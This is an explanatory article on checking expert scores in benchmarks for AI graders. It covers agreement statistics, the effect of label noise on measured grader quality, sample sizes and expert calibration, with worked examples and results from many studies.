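# Quality control of expert scores in benchmarks for AI graders

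## Expert-scored benchmarks for AI graders and the checks they need

An AI grader, also called an autograder, evaluator or LLM (large language model) judge, is an AI model that scores or compares the answers of AI models. Graders exist because much of what AI models now produce has no answer key. A few lines of code can check a multiple-choice letter or a final number, but not a proof, an essay or a laboratory plan, because good answers to such tasks can be worded in many ways and bad ones often look good. Even a correct final answer can mislead, because a solution may reach it through logical gaps and unjustified claims, as Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* The outputs can also be very long. Those graded in *Into the Unknown* (2026) were whole scientific papers that AI agents had written as follow-ups to published research.

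Human experts can judge open-ended model output, but they are slow and expensive. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, write that AI graders now score most of this output in language research. Researchers usually check these graders with a grader benchmark, a set of model answers with expert scores that can also be used to train graders. Errors in the expert scores make the assessment of a grader less accurate, so those scores need to be checked too.

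### How researchers build a grader benchmark

The first step is to collect answers, usually by running several models on the same questions. Ospanov and colleagues instead took correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors by hand, which let them control the kind of mistake a grader had to find.

The next step is to set a rubric, the written criteria and point values for scoring an answer. Olympiad proofs are scored from 0 to 7, and a rubric might award one point for a particular intermediate formula. Experts then score each answer against the rubric, and the score one expert gives one answer is called an expert score. The researchers use averaging, majority vote or discussion to turn one or more expert scores into a reference score, the final score treated as correct in the benchmark. Last, the AI grader scores the same answers, and the researchers measure how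 far its scores are from the reference scores.

Merging several opinions into one number discards information about how they differ. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), comparing AI judges with a pooled human label often makes them appear to match or surpass humans on items where the humans disagreed.

### What the scores decide: RAND's comparison of grading methods

A study from RAND, an American research organisation, gives a good idea of how much can hang on such data. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of getting a model to grade:

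- Single rubric: the model gets the whole rubric in one prompt and returns a score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- List of items: the model checks each required element separately and a program adds up the points.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into a tree of weighted sub-criteria.
- Prompt optimisation: a software framework, DSPy, searches for the prompt wording with the lowest error on synthetic examples.

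They ran these on five models from 2024 and 2025 and four datasets, whose reference scores came about in quite different ways.

| Dataset | Answers | Scorers | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 essays by school pupils | two or three expert graders per essay, scale 1–6 | aggregate of their scores |
| BioTAQ | 48 biology answers from one language model | three biologists with doctorates | average |
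| TwistDNA | logs of AI agents trying to order DNA (seven models, ten runs each) | one of three biologists with doctorates, scale 0–6 | that one score |
| HarmBench | 596 responses to harmful requests | three people, each giving 0 or 1 | sum, 0–3 |

Error was measured as normalised mean absolute error, the average gap between the grader's score and the reference score, rescaled so that datasets with different scales are comparable. The single rubric usually did best. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric had an error of 0.098, against 0.346 for the baseline, an older model that its developers had specially trained for grading. With metaprompting, GPT-4.1's error rose to 0.436. On TwistDNA, the single rubric reduced the error from a baseline of 0.129 to 0.038. In a small pilot on PERSUADE, the same grader came about 3 percentage points closer to the experts than three administrative assistants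 did. Grading the 47 essays cost $0.19 with the AI grader and $300 with the assistants.

Based on these results, Dev and colleagues recommend making the single rubric the default and using AI graders to replace or augment nonexpert humans in large evaluations. This advice rests entirely on distances from expert scores. The researchers also suspect that the datasets are close to exhausted, since the best errors are between roughly 0.04 and 0.12, and wrong reference scores or ambiguous questions may prevent anyone from measuring further improvement. TwistDNA has the lowest errors of the four datasets, but only one expert scored each log, so there is no way to tell how much of the remaining 0.038 comes from the grader and how much from the expert.

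### Four ways an expert score goes wrong

Suppose three experts score six answers on the 0–7 scale.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Answer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Expert B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Expert C | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

C scores each of answers 2 to 5 one point higher than A does. This is leniency, the opposite of severity, which is a scorer's consistent tendency to score lower than others. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) treats severity as a property of the scorer and subtracts it from the answer's quality, so a stricter scorer is expected to give the same answer a lower score. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) discuss severity alongside centrality, the tendency to score near the middle of the scale. These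 tendencies don't average out as the expert scores more answers.

C gave the sixth answer a zero, while A and B both gave it a 6. A gap that large suggests an outright mistake, such as C skipping a page or typing the score into the wrong row.

The one-point gap between A and B on the second answer is harder to interpret. It may be random inconsistency, where the same expert might give 5 on Monday and 4 on Thursday. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, list carelessness, distraction and tiredness among the reasons scoring drifts over time. Alternatively, the answer or the rubric may allow more than one score. If the rubric doesn't specify whether to deduct two points or three for a missing justification, 5 and 4 are both defensible. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. Extra scorers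 would average out random inconsistency, but an ambiguous rubric needs rewriting.

Errors can also hide each other. C is the most lenient of the three experts but has the lowest average, 3.3 against 3.7 for A and 3.5 for B, so anyone who judged severity by averages would think C was the strictest. If the benchmark averages the experts' scores, the sixth answer gets a reference score of 4, which none of them gave.

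### Measures of agreement

Researchers summarise how well scores match with a handful of statistics, and these respond very differently to the errors above.

The share within one point is the fraction of answers on which two experts differ by at most one point. It is 100% for A and B and 83% for A and C. This measure is easy to understand, but it treats a difference of two points the same as a difference of six, and it doesn't correct for chance agreement. If nearly all answers deserve a 0, two scorers who give zeros without reading the answers will agree almost perfectly.

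Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 0.50 for A and C, but 0.99 without the sixth answer. A single blunder therefore halves the correlation, while C's steady leniency barely affects it. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, gives the standard warning that two annotators' scores can correlate perfectly even when one annotator consistently scores higher than the other.

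A correlation computed from average grades can also hide errors on single proofs, because those errors can cancel out. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between an AI grader and human experts on basic and advanced proof problems, but each data point is the average grade of one of 14 models. The paper recommends the grader as a supplement to human checking when individual grades have to be right.

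Cohen's kappa counts exact matches between two scorers and corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A and B match on five of six answers. Each uses six different scores, five of which the other also uses, so chance agreement is 5/36 and kappa is 25/31, or 0.81. A and C match exactly only on the first answer, and their kappa is 0.06. This is harsh on C because plain kappa treats a small disagreement the same as a large one.

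Quadratic-weighted kappa fixes this by squaring the gaps. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the two scorers to the average squared gap expected if their scores were unrelated. For A and C, the average squared gap is 6.67 (the sixth answer supplies 36 of the 40 points in the sum) and the expected average is 13.22, so kappa is 0.50. Without the sixth answer, kappa is 0.94, slightly below the correlation of 0.99 because kappa, unlike correlation, falls when one scorer is more lenient. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) cautions that kappa can shift with the mix of scores in the data, so a value from a benchmark full of zeros and sevens may not be comparable to one from a benchmark of middling answers.

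Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement, but it works with any number of scorers and allows missing scores. It therefore suits benchmarks in which each expert scores only some answers. With squared differences, alpha for the three experts is 0.66, and it rises to 0.94 when the sixth answer is left out.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between scorers or noise. Its versions differ in whether a constant offset between scorers counts as disagreement, and in whether the figure describes one expert's score or the average of several. If constant offsets are ignored, the three experts' ICC is 0.64 for a single score and 0.84 for their average. The 0.84 is high, but it describes the averages as a group, including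 the doubtful average of 4 for the sixth answer.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and C, without answer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one point | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Agreement statistics differ in the same way on real data. In Ospanov and colleagues' study, the two experts gave identical scores to 58% of the proofs and came within one point on 85%, with a correlation of 0.89 and a weighted kappa of 0.76. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.44 and an ICC of 0.89 for one panel of reviewers. The two values are compatible because the alpha describes how well individual reviewers agree, while this ICC describes the reliability of the whole panel's average score. A reader who sees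 only the alpha gets a very different impression of the scores from one who sees only the ICC.

The scoring scale limits which agreement measures are suitable. For graded scores such as 0–7, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend weighted kappa or another measure that takes the order of the scores into account. They also show that Pearson correlation and the usual rank correlations are equal on yes-or-no criteria, so reporting more than one of them adds no information.

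There is no agreed pass mark for alpha. Under a common rule from Krippendorff, scores are reliable if alpha is at least 0.8 and unreliable if it is below 0.667. Klie and colleagues collect several such rules and call the boundaries arbitrary. The three experts' scores fail Krippendorff's rule because one score out of eighteen is bad.

### Reliability and validity

All these measures concern reliability, which is how consistent the scores would be if other experts, or the same experts again, scored the answers. Validity is how well the scores measure the intended quality. Klie and colleagues treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. No agreement statistic can establish validity, because experts who trained together may misread the rubric in the same way and agree perfectly on wrong scores.

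Mukherjee and colleagues compared 42 AI graders with human raters on two benchmarks in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the graders agreed with one another about as much as the humans did, but their agreement with the humans was only 58–66% as high as the humans' agreement with one another. Most of that gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for human-rights cases. The alpha among three AI judges was 0.41, but each judge correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average of three human annotators. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the humans' own alpha was 0.09 and even a perfect judge could not closely track such a noisy average.

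HarmBench, as RAND used it, raises a different validity problem. The reference score is the number of people, out of three, who saw harmful behaviour in a response. The AI graders' rubric instead measures how much the response helps with the harmful request, with 1 meaning minimal help and 2 moderate help. A response that fully complies therefore gets a reference score of 2 if one of the three people misjudges it, as if it had given only moderate help.

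### The usual order of the checks

"Calibration" and "cross-validation" can be confusing in this literature because papers use each word in different senses. "Calibration" can mean practice for the scorers. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), clinicians scoring conversations with health chatbots at first scored too high, then overcorrected, and settled down after guides and worked examples. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) instead uses the word for the match between an AI system's stated confidence and experts' ratings. "Cross-validation" in machine learning usually means rotating which part of the data is used for testing, and Dev and colleagues use it this way when they tune their criteria trees. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), it means comparing one AI judge with four others. For expert scores, the useful sense is a check against scores that other people or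 another method produced independently, or against expert scores that the researchers had held back.

With the terms sorted out, a common order of work looks like this:

1. In a calibration round, experts score the same answers, compare results and settle how to read the rubric.
2. They score the main set independently, with two experts on some or all of the answers (double scoring).
3. Researchers search for deviant scores, which lie far from what other evidence about the answer predicts, and for deviant annotators, whose scores as a whole fit the others' badly.
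4. Experts settle disagreements by discussion or through a further expert (adjudication), or a statistical model adjusts for severity, and reference scores result.
5. Researchers compare those scores with an independent alternative.
6. They publish what they did and how well the scores agreed.

This pattern is not a standard. Klie and colleagues found no checklist for quality management as a whole and rated the quality management effort as subpar in 30% of the studies they assessed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to report whether they validated an automatic grader against humans and how closely the two agreed, but leaves the procedure to them.

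Projects choose different checks and apply them in different orders. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts first scored 108 proofs and discussed their differences. A team of five then scored the main sets, double-scoring over 40% of the solutions, and discussed every gap of more than one point until they reached a consensus. For *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), which concerns chart quality, annotators scored first, an algorithm proposed ways to resolve their conflicts, and three experts then reviewed all 3,090 samples and accepted, changed or rejected the proposals.

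## How errors in expert scores distort the measured quality of a grader

Random errors in expert scores make an AI grader look worse than it is. Two formulas give the size of the effect, one for scores on a scale and one for right-or-wrong labels. Both assume that the experts' errors are unrelated to the quality of the answer and to the grader's errors, which is often untrue.

### Graded scores

Suppose that each expert score is the true quality of the answer plus a random error. The variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, is then the variance of true quality plus the variance of the errors. Reliability, like the ICC, is the share that comes from true quality:

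reliability = variance of true quality / variance of expert scores

A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random errors don't change the covariance between grader and expert, because they are unrelated to the grader's scores. They do increase the standard deviation of the expert scores, so the correlation falls:

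observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Random errors in expert scores lower a grader's measured correlation with those scores, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If the expert scores have a reliability of 0.64, a grader whose correlation with true quality is 0.90 has a measured correlation of only 0.90 × √0.64 = 0.72, and even a perfect grader reaches only 0.80.

If the grader gives the same answer different scores on different runs, the measured correlation is also multiplied by the square root of the grader's own reliability. With a grader reliability of 0.90, the correlation falls from 0.72 to 0.68. Anyone who plans to run the grader once per answer should not correct for this factor, because the inconsistency is a real flaw in the grader.

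Averaging several experts raises reliability. For k experts who each have reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives:

reliability of the average = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

| Experts averaged | Reliability | Correlation of a perfect grader | Correlation of a grader with true value 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.795 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

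Adding a second expert raises the limit for a perfect grader more than adding the next three together. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55 for a single rater, depending on the criterion. By the formula, averaging three raters increases the reliability to 0.74 to 0.78, which raises the limit from about 0.70–0.74 to 0.86–0.88.

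Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, proposes reporting this limit for every dataset of subjective ratings and shows that its square estimates how well the ratings would correlate with a second set collected in the same way. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives a similar limit from the variance of the ratings and the number of raters. A grader whose correlation with the ratings is near the limit has little room for real improvement, even if that correlation is well below 1. A low correlation on very reliable data is probably due to the grader's own errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the average of the nine annotators' scores had an ICC of 0.996, so noise in the human scores could explain almost none of a grader's shortfall from a perfect correlation.

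Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the expert scores' reliability estimates the true correlation, but this is risky when reliability is low. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a human-rights study, reports an alpha of 0.09. If that is roughly the reliability of one annotator, the average of three annotators has a reliability of 0.23, and a perfect grader would have a correlation of only 0.48 with that average. The observed correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 then become 0.33 to 0.69 after correction, but a slightly different alpha would change these values a great deal.

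### Right-or-wrong labels

With two possible labels, a grader matches the expert if both are right or both are wrong. If the grader's true accuracy is a and the expert errs independently at rate e, then:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

At e = 0.1, a grader with 95% accuracy appears to have 86%, one with 90% appears to have 82%, and a perfect grader appears to have 90%. Expert errors multiply every gap between graders by 1 − 2e, which here reduces a five-point gap to four.

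If two experts score each answer, their error rate e can be estimated from how often they agree. Experts who err independently at rate e agree on a share 1 − 2e(1 − e) of answers, so 82% agreement implies e = 0.1. A majority vote of three such experts is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a grader that is 95% accurate appears 92% accurate when measured against that vote.

### Errors that are not random

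If a grader and an expert make the same mistakes, their agreement overstates the grader's quality. Suppose that each errs on 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of answers. If half of the grader's errors fall on answers that the expert also gets wrong, perhaps because both favour fluent writing, they agree on 90%. A perfect grader would also agree with this expert on 90%, so the agreement rate is not enough to tell the two graders apart.

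Experts can also agree on something other than the intended quality. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested this on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) had scored separately. The same AI grader had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Noise doesn't explain the gap, because the averaged scores of both groups were reliable. On coherence, for instance, their reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so both panels look sound under the attenuation formula. Going from the smallest grader to one 64 times larger raised agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left agreement with the crowdworkers near zero. The experts' average scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the grader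 did.

Narayanan also measured how much of the variance in scores was explained by which of 16 systems had written the summary. It was 18–34% for the experts but only about 1% for the crowdworkers, whose scores varied more with the source article. The crowdworkers' scores are therefore of little use for comparing systems, however consistent they are. This doesn't prove that the experts were right, and their measured reliability is probably too high, because they saw one another's first-round scores before scoring a second time. Alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. Seeing a colleague's score can correct a slip, but it can also spread a mistake, so estimates of reliability should come from scores given independently.

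Correlation also misses a constant offset, such as expert C's leniency. The AI grader in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had a rank correlation of 0.54 with experts and was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that AI graders also differ from one another in severity on practice exam essays. An offset changes who clears a pass mark, but it does not affect how models rank unless the grader is more lenient toward some models than others.

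That last case is dangerous because high agreement doesn't rule it out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined false positives, where a statistical test on a grader's scores finds a difference between two equally good systems. For most agreement measures on graded scores, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was high. This is plausibly because a consistent grader's scores have little random noise, so a small bias toward one system easily looks significant. The paper recommends having humans score a subset, estimating the grader's bias from it and correcting the full results, though this doesn't remove any bias in the human scores.

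### Dependence on the mix of answers

Reliability and correlation both depend on how much the answers differ in quality. In the earlier example, reliability was 0.64 and the observed correlation was 0.72. If the standard deviation of true quality were halved while the grader and experts made errors of the same size, reliability would drop to 0.31 and the observed correlation to 0.40.

This happened in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), where AI graders judged whether two database entries describe the same thing. The graders' scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with the humans' scores overall, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among the pairs that really matched. The humans had scored every matching pair high, so there were hardly any differences to correlate with. The graders may also have been biased, because some prompts revealed the label. Similarly, the human-rights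 annotators had a low alpha even though their scores were within one point of each other 87–91% of the time.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) ran a simulation that held the grader's error rate at 4.72% and varied only the spread of the answers. This moved KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes-or-no checklists, from 0.01 to 0.68. On a real set of constructed answers, for which the correct verdicts were known, KR-20 was 0.522 for the grader's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A flawless grader would have got almost the same value, so the 0.52 is not evidence that the grader was mediocre.

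Plain accuracy also depends on the mix of strong and weak answers, because graders' rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection usually differ. Zhu's grader accepted 10.4% of the checklist elements that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. At these rates, it would misjudge about 1% of elements in a set of strong answers with a tenth of the elements missing, and about 9% in a set of weak answers with nine tenths missing.

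Middling answers seem to be especially hard for AI graders. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, compared several graders with a biology education expert on two questions answered by 152 pupils. The rubric had ten yes-or-no criteria, and the measure was the number of criteria on which a grader differed from the expert. The figures for the first question were:

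| Expert's score | Second expert | Model trained on 669 pupils' answers | GPT-5.2 with ten examples per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 2.96 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time, differed on an average of 2.6 criteria across scores 4 to 7, but on only 0.7 across scores 0, 1, 9 and 10. A benchmark made up of clear successes and failures would therefore greatly overstate its accuracy. The second question showed the same pattern, except that Claude Opus 4.5 did very badly and was worst on answers that deserved a zero.

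Low expert reliability can't explain the drop in this study, because the second expert's scores were close to the first's across the whole scale. That agreement may not carry over to other benchmarks, because the first expert had written the rubric and the two had practised together on earlier answers. A benchmark should report agreement separately for each score level, and it needs enough answers with mid-range scores to do so.

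### Agreement between experts as a yardstick

Even a perfect grader can't fully agree with noisy scores, so researchers often compare a grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. The best-known example is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compared an AI model's output with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers also built an AI grader for 220 of the tasks.

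A judgment counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the gap between two judgments, so a tie and a clear preference have an agreement of 0.5. Agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the grader and experts.

A coin flip would get 50% on this measure, so the grader scored 15.7 points above chance and the experts 20.8. The grader's margin over chance is therefore about three quarters of the experts', though the paper describes it as only 5% below them. If each comparison has a right answer, ties are ignored and experts err independently, the label-noise formula implies that experts who agree 70.8% of the time are each right 82% of the time. The grader is then right 74% of the time, which makes the gap eight points rather than five.

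These assumptions are doubtful for GDPval, since experts also considered style and appearance, on which there may be no right answer. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's, they favored the model's work in 23% of their ratings. How much of this disagreement is error and how much is taste is unknown.

The averages also hide variation between models. Agreement was highest for weak models, because their work is easy to tell apart from a professional's. GPT-4o's work won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human's work would have agreed with most of those judgments. The GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models favour their own answers. This lower agreement matters more than the five-point average gap when comparing OpenAI's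 models with a competitor's. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

A later version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues gives the same two rates and adds that expert-written rubrics guide the grader. Others have since reused the tasks with different graders. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDPval-AA v2.1, in which a panel of AI judges compares the outputs. OpenAI's 65.7% figure is not evidence about that panel because it comes from a different grader.

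A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between experts is not a ceiling, although many papers call it one. In the example with 10% label error, the experts agree with each other 82% of the time, and a grader with 95% accuracy agrees with them 86% of the time. The real ceiling is 90%, the rate at which a perfect grader would agree with them. If errors are independent, a grader that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is as accurate as one expert, which is a low bar when the experts are unreliable. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two experts scoring conversations about conflict resolution and project management reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64 after several calibration rounds. The AI grader did about as well, and the researchers then relied on it alone for the larger analysis.

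Replacing experts with an equally accurate grader can make results worse, because different experts' errors partly cancel out across a large benchmark, while a single grader applies the same biases to every answer.

The comparison must also measure the grader and each expert against the same reference. Comparing a grader with the average of three experts, but the experts only with each other, favours the grader because an average is less noisy than one expert's scores. If a single expert's scores have a reliability of 0.64, a grader exactly as good as one expert would correlate at 0.73 with the average, while the experts would correlate at 0.64 with each other. Mukherjee and colleagues found this effect in their data. On one criterion the graders came out ahead of the humans, but in matched pairs agreement was 0.42 for the graders and 0.47 for the humans. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*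 recommends holding out one human and comparing both that person and the grader with the remaining humans, separately for items with high and low human agreement. This reduced GPT-4's apparent advantage on disputed descriptions of code changes.

Some researchers formally test how a grader's agreement with humans compares with the humans' agreement with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a grader human-like if its average kappa with humans is within one standard deviation of the humans' own average of 0.801. This band widens when the humans vary more, which makes the test easier to pass. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) uses the alternative annotator test alongside ordinary agreement figures.

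Expressing agreement as a percentage of the human level can make a large gap look small. *MKA* (2026), which applies GDPval's measure to pass-or-fail criteria, reports that the grader agreed with humans 96.2% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. It describes the grader's agreement as 96.4% of the human level, but the grader disagreed with a human 19 times as often as another human did. Part of the gap may arise because the humans saw the task's input files and the grader didn't.

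### How many scored answers are needed

Small benchmarks give imprecise results. With 48 answers, the size of RAND's BioTAQ set, an observed correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 0.83. With 100 answers, the interval is still about 0.61 to 0.80.

To separate two graders, both should score the same answers. Take the graders with true accuracies of 95% and 90%, which appear as 86% and 82% at a label error of 10%, and suppose that they give different verdicts on a tenth of the answers. Only those answers can show which grader is better. The 95% interval for the difference is approximately:

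observed difference ± 1.96 × √((share of differing verdicts − difference²) / number of answers)

With 200 answers, the measured difference between the two graders is 4 ± 4.3 percentage points, a range that includes zero. The range would widen to 4 ± 7.2 if the analysis ignored that both graders scored the same answers. The benchmark needs about 480 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With error-free expert scores, it would need only about 310, because the measured difference would be five points instead of four.

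Improving the labels isn't always the best use of the budget, however. With three experts per answer and a majority vote, about 345 answers would be enough, but they would require more than 1,000 expert scores instead of 480. If the errors are independent, scoring more answers once each is a cheaper way to decide which grader is better. Some answers still need to be scored twice to estimate e.

All these figures assume that the answers are independent, but answers to the same question are not, since a grader that misreads the question tends to grade all of them wrongly. Treating the 1,800 verdicts in Zhu's 180 answers as independent would give an interval of 3.7% to 5.7% for the grader's error rate. But the answers came from only 13 questions, and resampling whole questions gave 2.6% to 6.9%, which is more than twice as wide. Adding questions to a benchmark therefore helps more than adding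 answers to existing questions.

Researchers can also choose more carefully which answers experts label. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, do this using scores from other AI models, which are cheap to collect. They first calculate how well the grader agrees with these models on the full set of answers. Then they draw 20 random subsets of the size the budget allows and pick the one where that agreement is closest to its full-set value. Experts label only this subset.

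Across four datasets and budgets of 5 to 50 answers, the method estimated agreement with humans 18.7% more accurately than random selection and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. These figures are averages over many repetitions, but a real project gets only one trial. In a single trial, the method beat random selection only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 labels the two were about even. The method also assumes that a subset representative of agreement among models is representative of agreement with humans. When this assumption is false, the method can do worse than random selection.

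## Calibration: bringing experts to a common scale

Experts who read the same rubric can still apply it with different strictness. Before scoring starts, they can practise on the same answers and agree how to read the rubric. After scoring, a statistician can estimate how strict each expert was and adjust the scores to compensate, which is known as severity correction. Unlike practice, severity correction can't change how experts reason about an answer, but it works on scores that already exist.

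### A calibration round, step by step

The organisers first choose practice answers. These should cover the whole range of quality and include borderline cases, since experts rarely disagree about perfect or empty answers. The organisers should leave the practice answers out of the final benchmark, because scores that experts have discussed are no longer independent.

Each expert then scores the practice answers alone, without seeing colleagues' scores, an AI grader's scores or the name of the model that wrote the answer. The organisers then compare the experts' scores. The average gap between experts indicates how much more harshly one scores than another, and the largest gaps on single answers suggest mistakes or unclear rules.

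In the discussion that follows, experts explain which line of the rubric led them to each score. If C gives a point for a correct idea without a proof and A doesn't, the group has to choose one reading. It can either rewrite the rubric or agree to read it that way from now on. Rewriting is usually better for a grader benchmark because the AI grader will get the written rubric. If the experts settle a rule only in conversation, the grader will lose marks for breaking a rule it was never given.

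The experts next score new practice answers, because rescoring the old ones would mostly test their memory. They repeat this until they meet a threshold the organisers set in advance, such as 90% of scores within one point.

Small practice sets make such thresholds easy to pass by luck. Suppose two experts agree to within a point on 70% of answers. With ten practice answers, they have a 15% chance of agreeing on at least nine. Over three rounds, their chance of passing at least once is 38%, even if neither expert improves. With 40 answers per round and the same 90% threshold, that chance is below 1%.

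Experts can also become stricter or more lenient after they pass. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on work-sample tests, notes that these changes in severity need monitoring. The usual tool is the anchor item, an answer with an agreed score. Some anchor items are worked examples during training, and the organisers can later mix others into the main set to check whether an expert still gives the agreed scores.

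The number of anchor items needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drift is roughly:

anchor items = 8 × (standard deviation of the expert's gaps from the agreed scores / size of the drift)²

If those gaps have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a drift of half a point takes about 32 anchor items, while detecting a drift of a full point takes about eight. Experts may remember an anchor item and repeat their old score, so a long project needs several comparable sets. Anchor items also can't show whether the agreed score is wrong, and if it is, every expert is calibrated to the same error.

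### How four projects did it

Most actual protocols are shorter than this. *PatientAgentBench*, the benchmark of health chatbots, had the most rounds. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) had people score recordings of customer-service calls handled by an AI voice agent. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask about gaps and contradictions in scientific requests. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) measured how often models offer reassurance instead of practical advice.

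| Project | Scorers | Practice | How the project handled differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PatientAgentBench* | eight clinicians, split between clinical and operational criteria | three rounds | guides and worked examples | two major disagreements left in the last round |
| Sayyad and colleagues | three contractors | one round of five recordings | a meeting to agree on a reading; rubric unchanged | average scores up to 1.12 points apart on a 1–5 scale |
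| Somasekharan and colleagues | one expert | five cases | reworded rubric; expected scores unchanged | expert flagged five of 80 cases as ambiguous |
| Ariel and Laban | the two authors | ten responses | discussion of gaps of two points or more, after the main scoring | weighted kappa of 0.76 to 0.91 |

The voice-agent study suggests that one calibration meeting may not be enough. The three contractors scored five recordings on eight qualities, discussed their disagreements with a moderator and then started on the main set of 209. In that set, one contractor averaged 3.66 for audio clarity and another averaged 4.78. On speech clarity, all three were within a point of each other on only 51% of recordings. Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.15 and 0.08 on every quality. Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alphas to scores bunched near the top of the scale. That is fair for some qualities,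 but bunching doesn't explain a gap of more than a point between two contractors' averages.

A second practice round might have revealed the problem in time, though probably not with five recordings. If the gap between two scorers varies by about a point from one recording to the next, the average gap over five recordings has a standard error of 0.45 points. Sayyad and colleagues also conclude that two of the eight qualities need a better rubric, because people disagreed about what the criteria meant. The meeting had not changed the descriptions of each score level.

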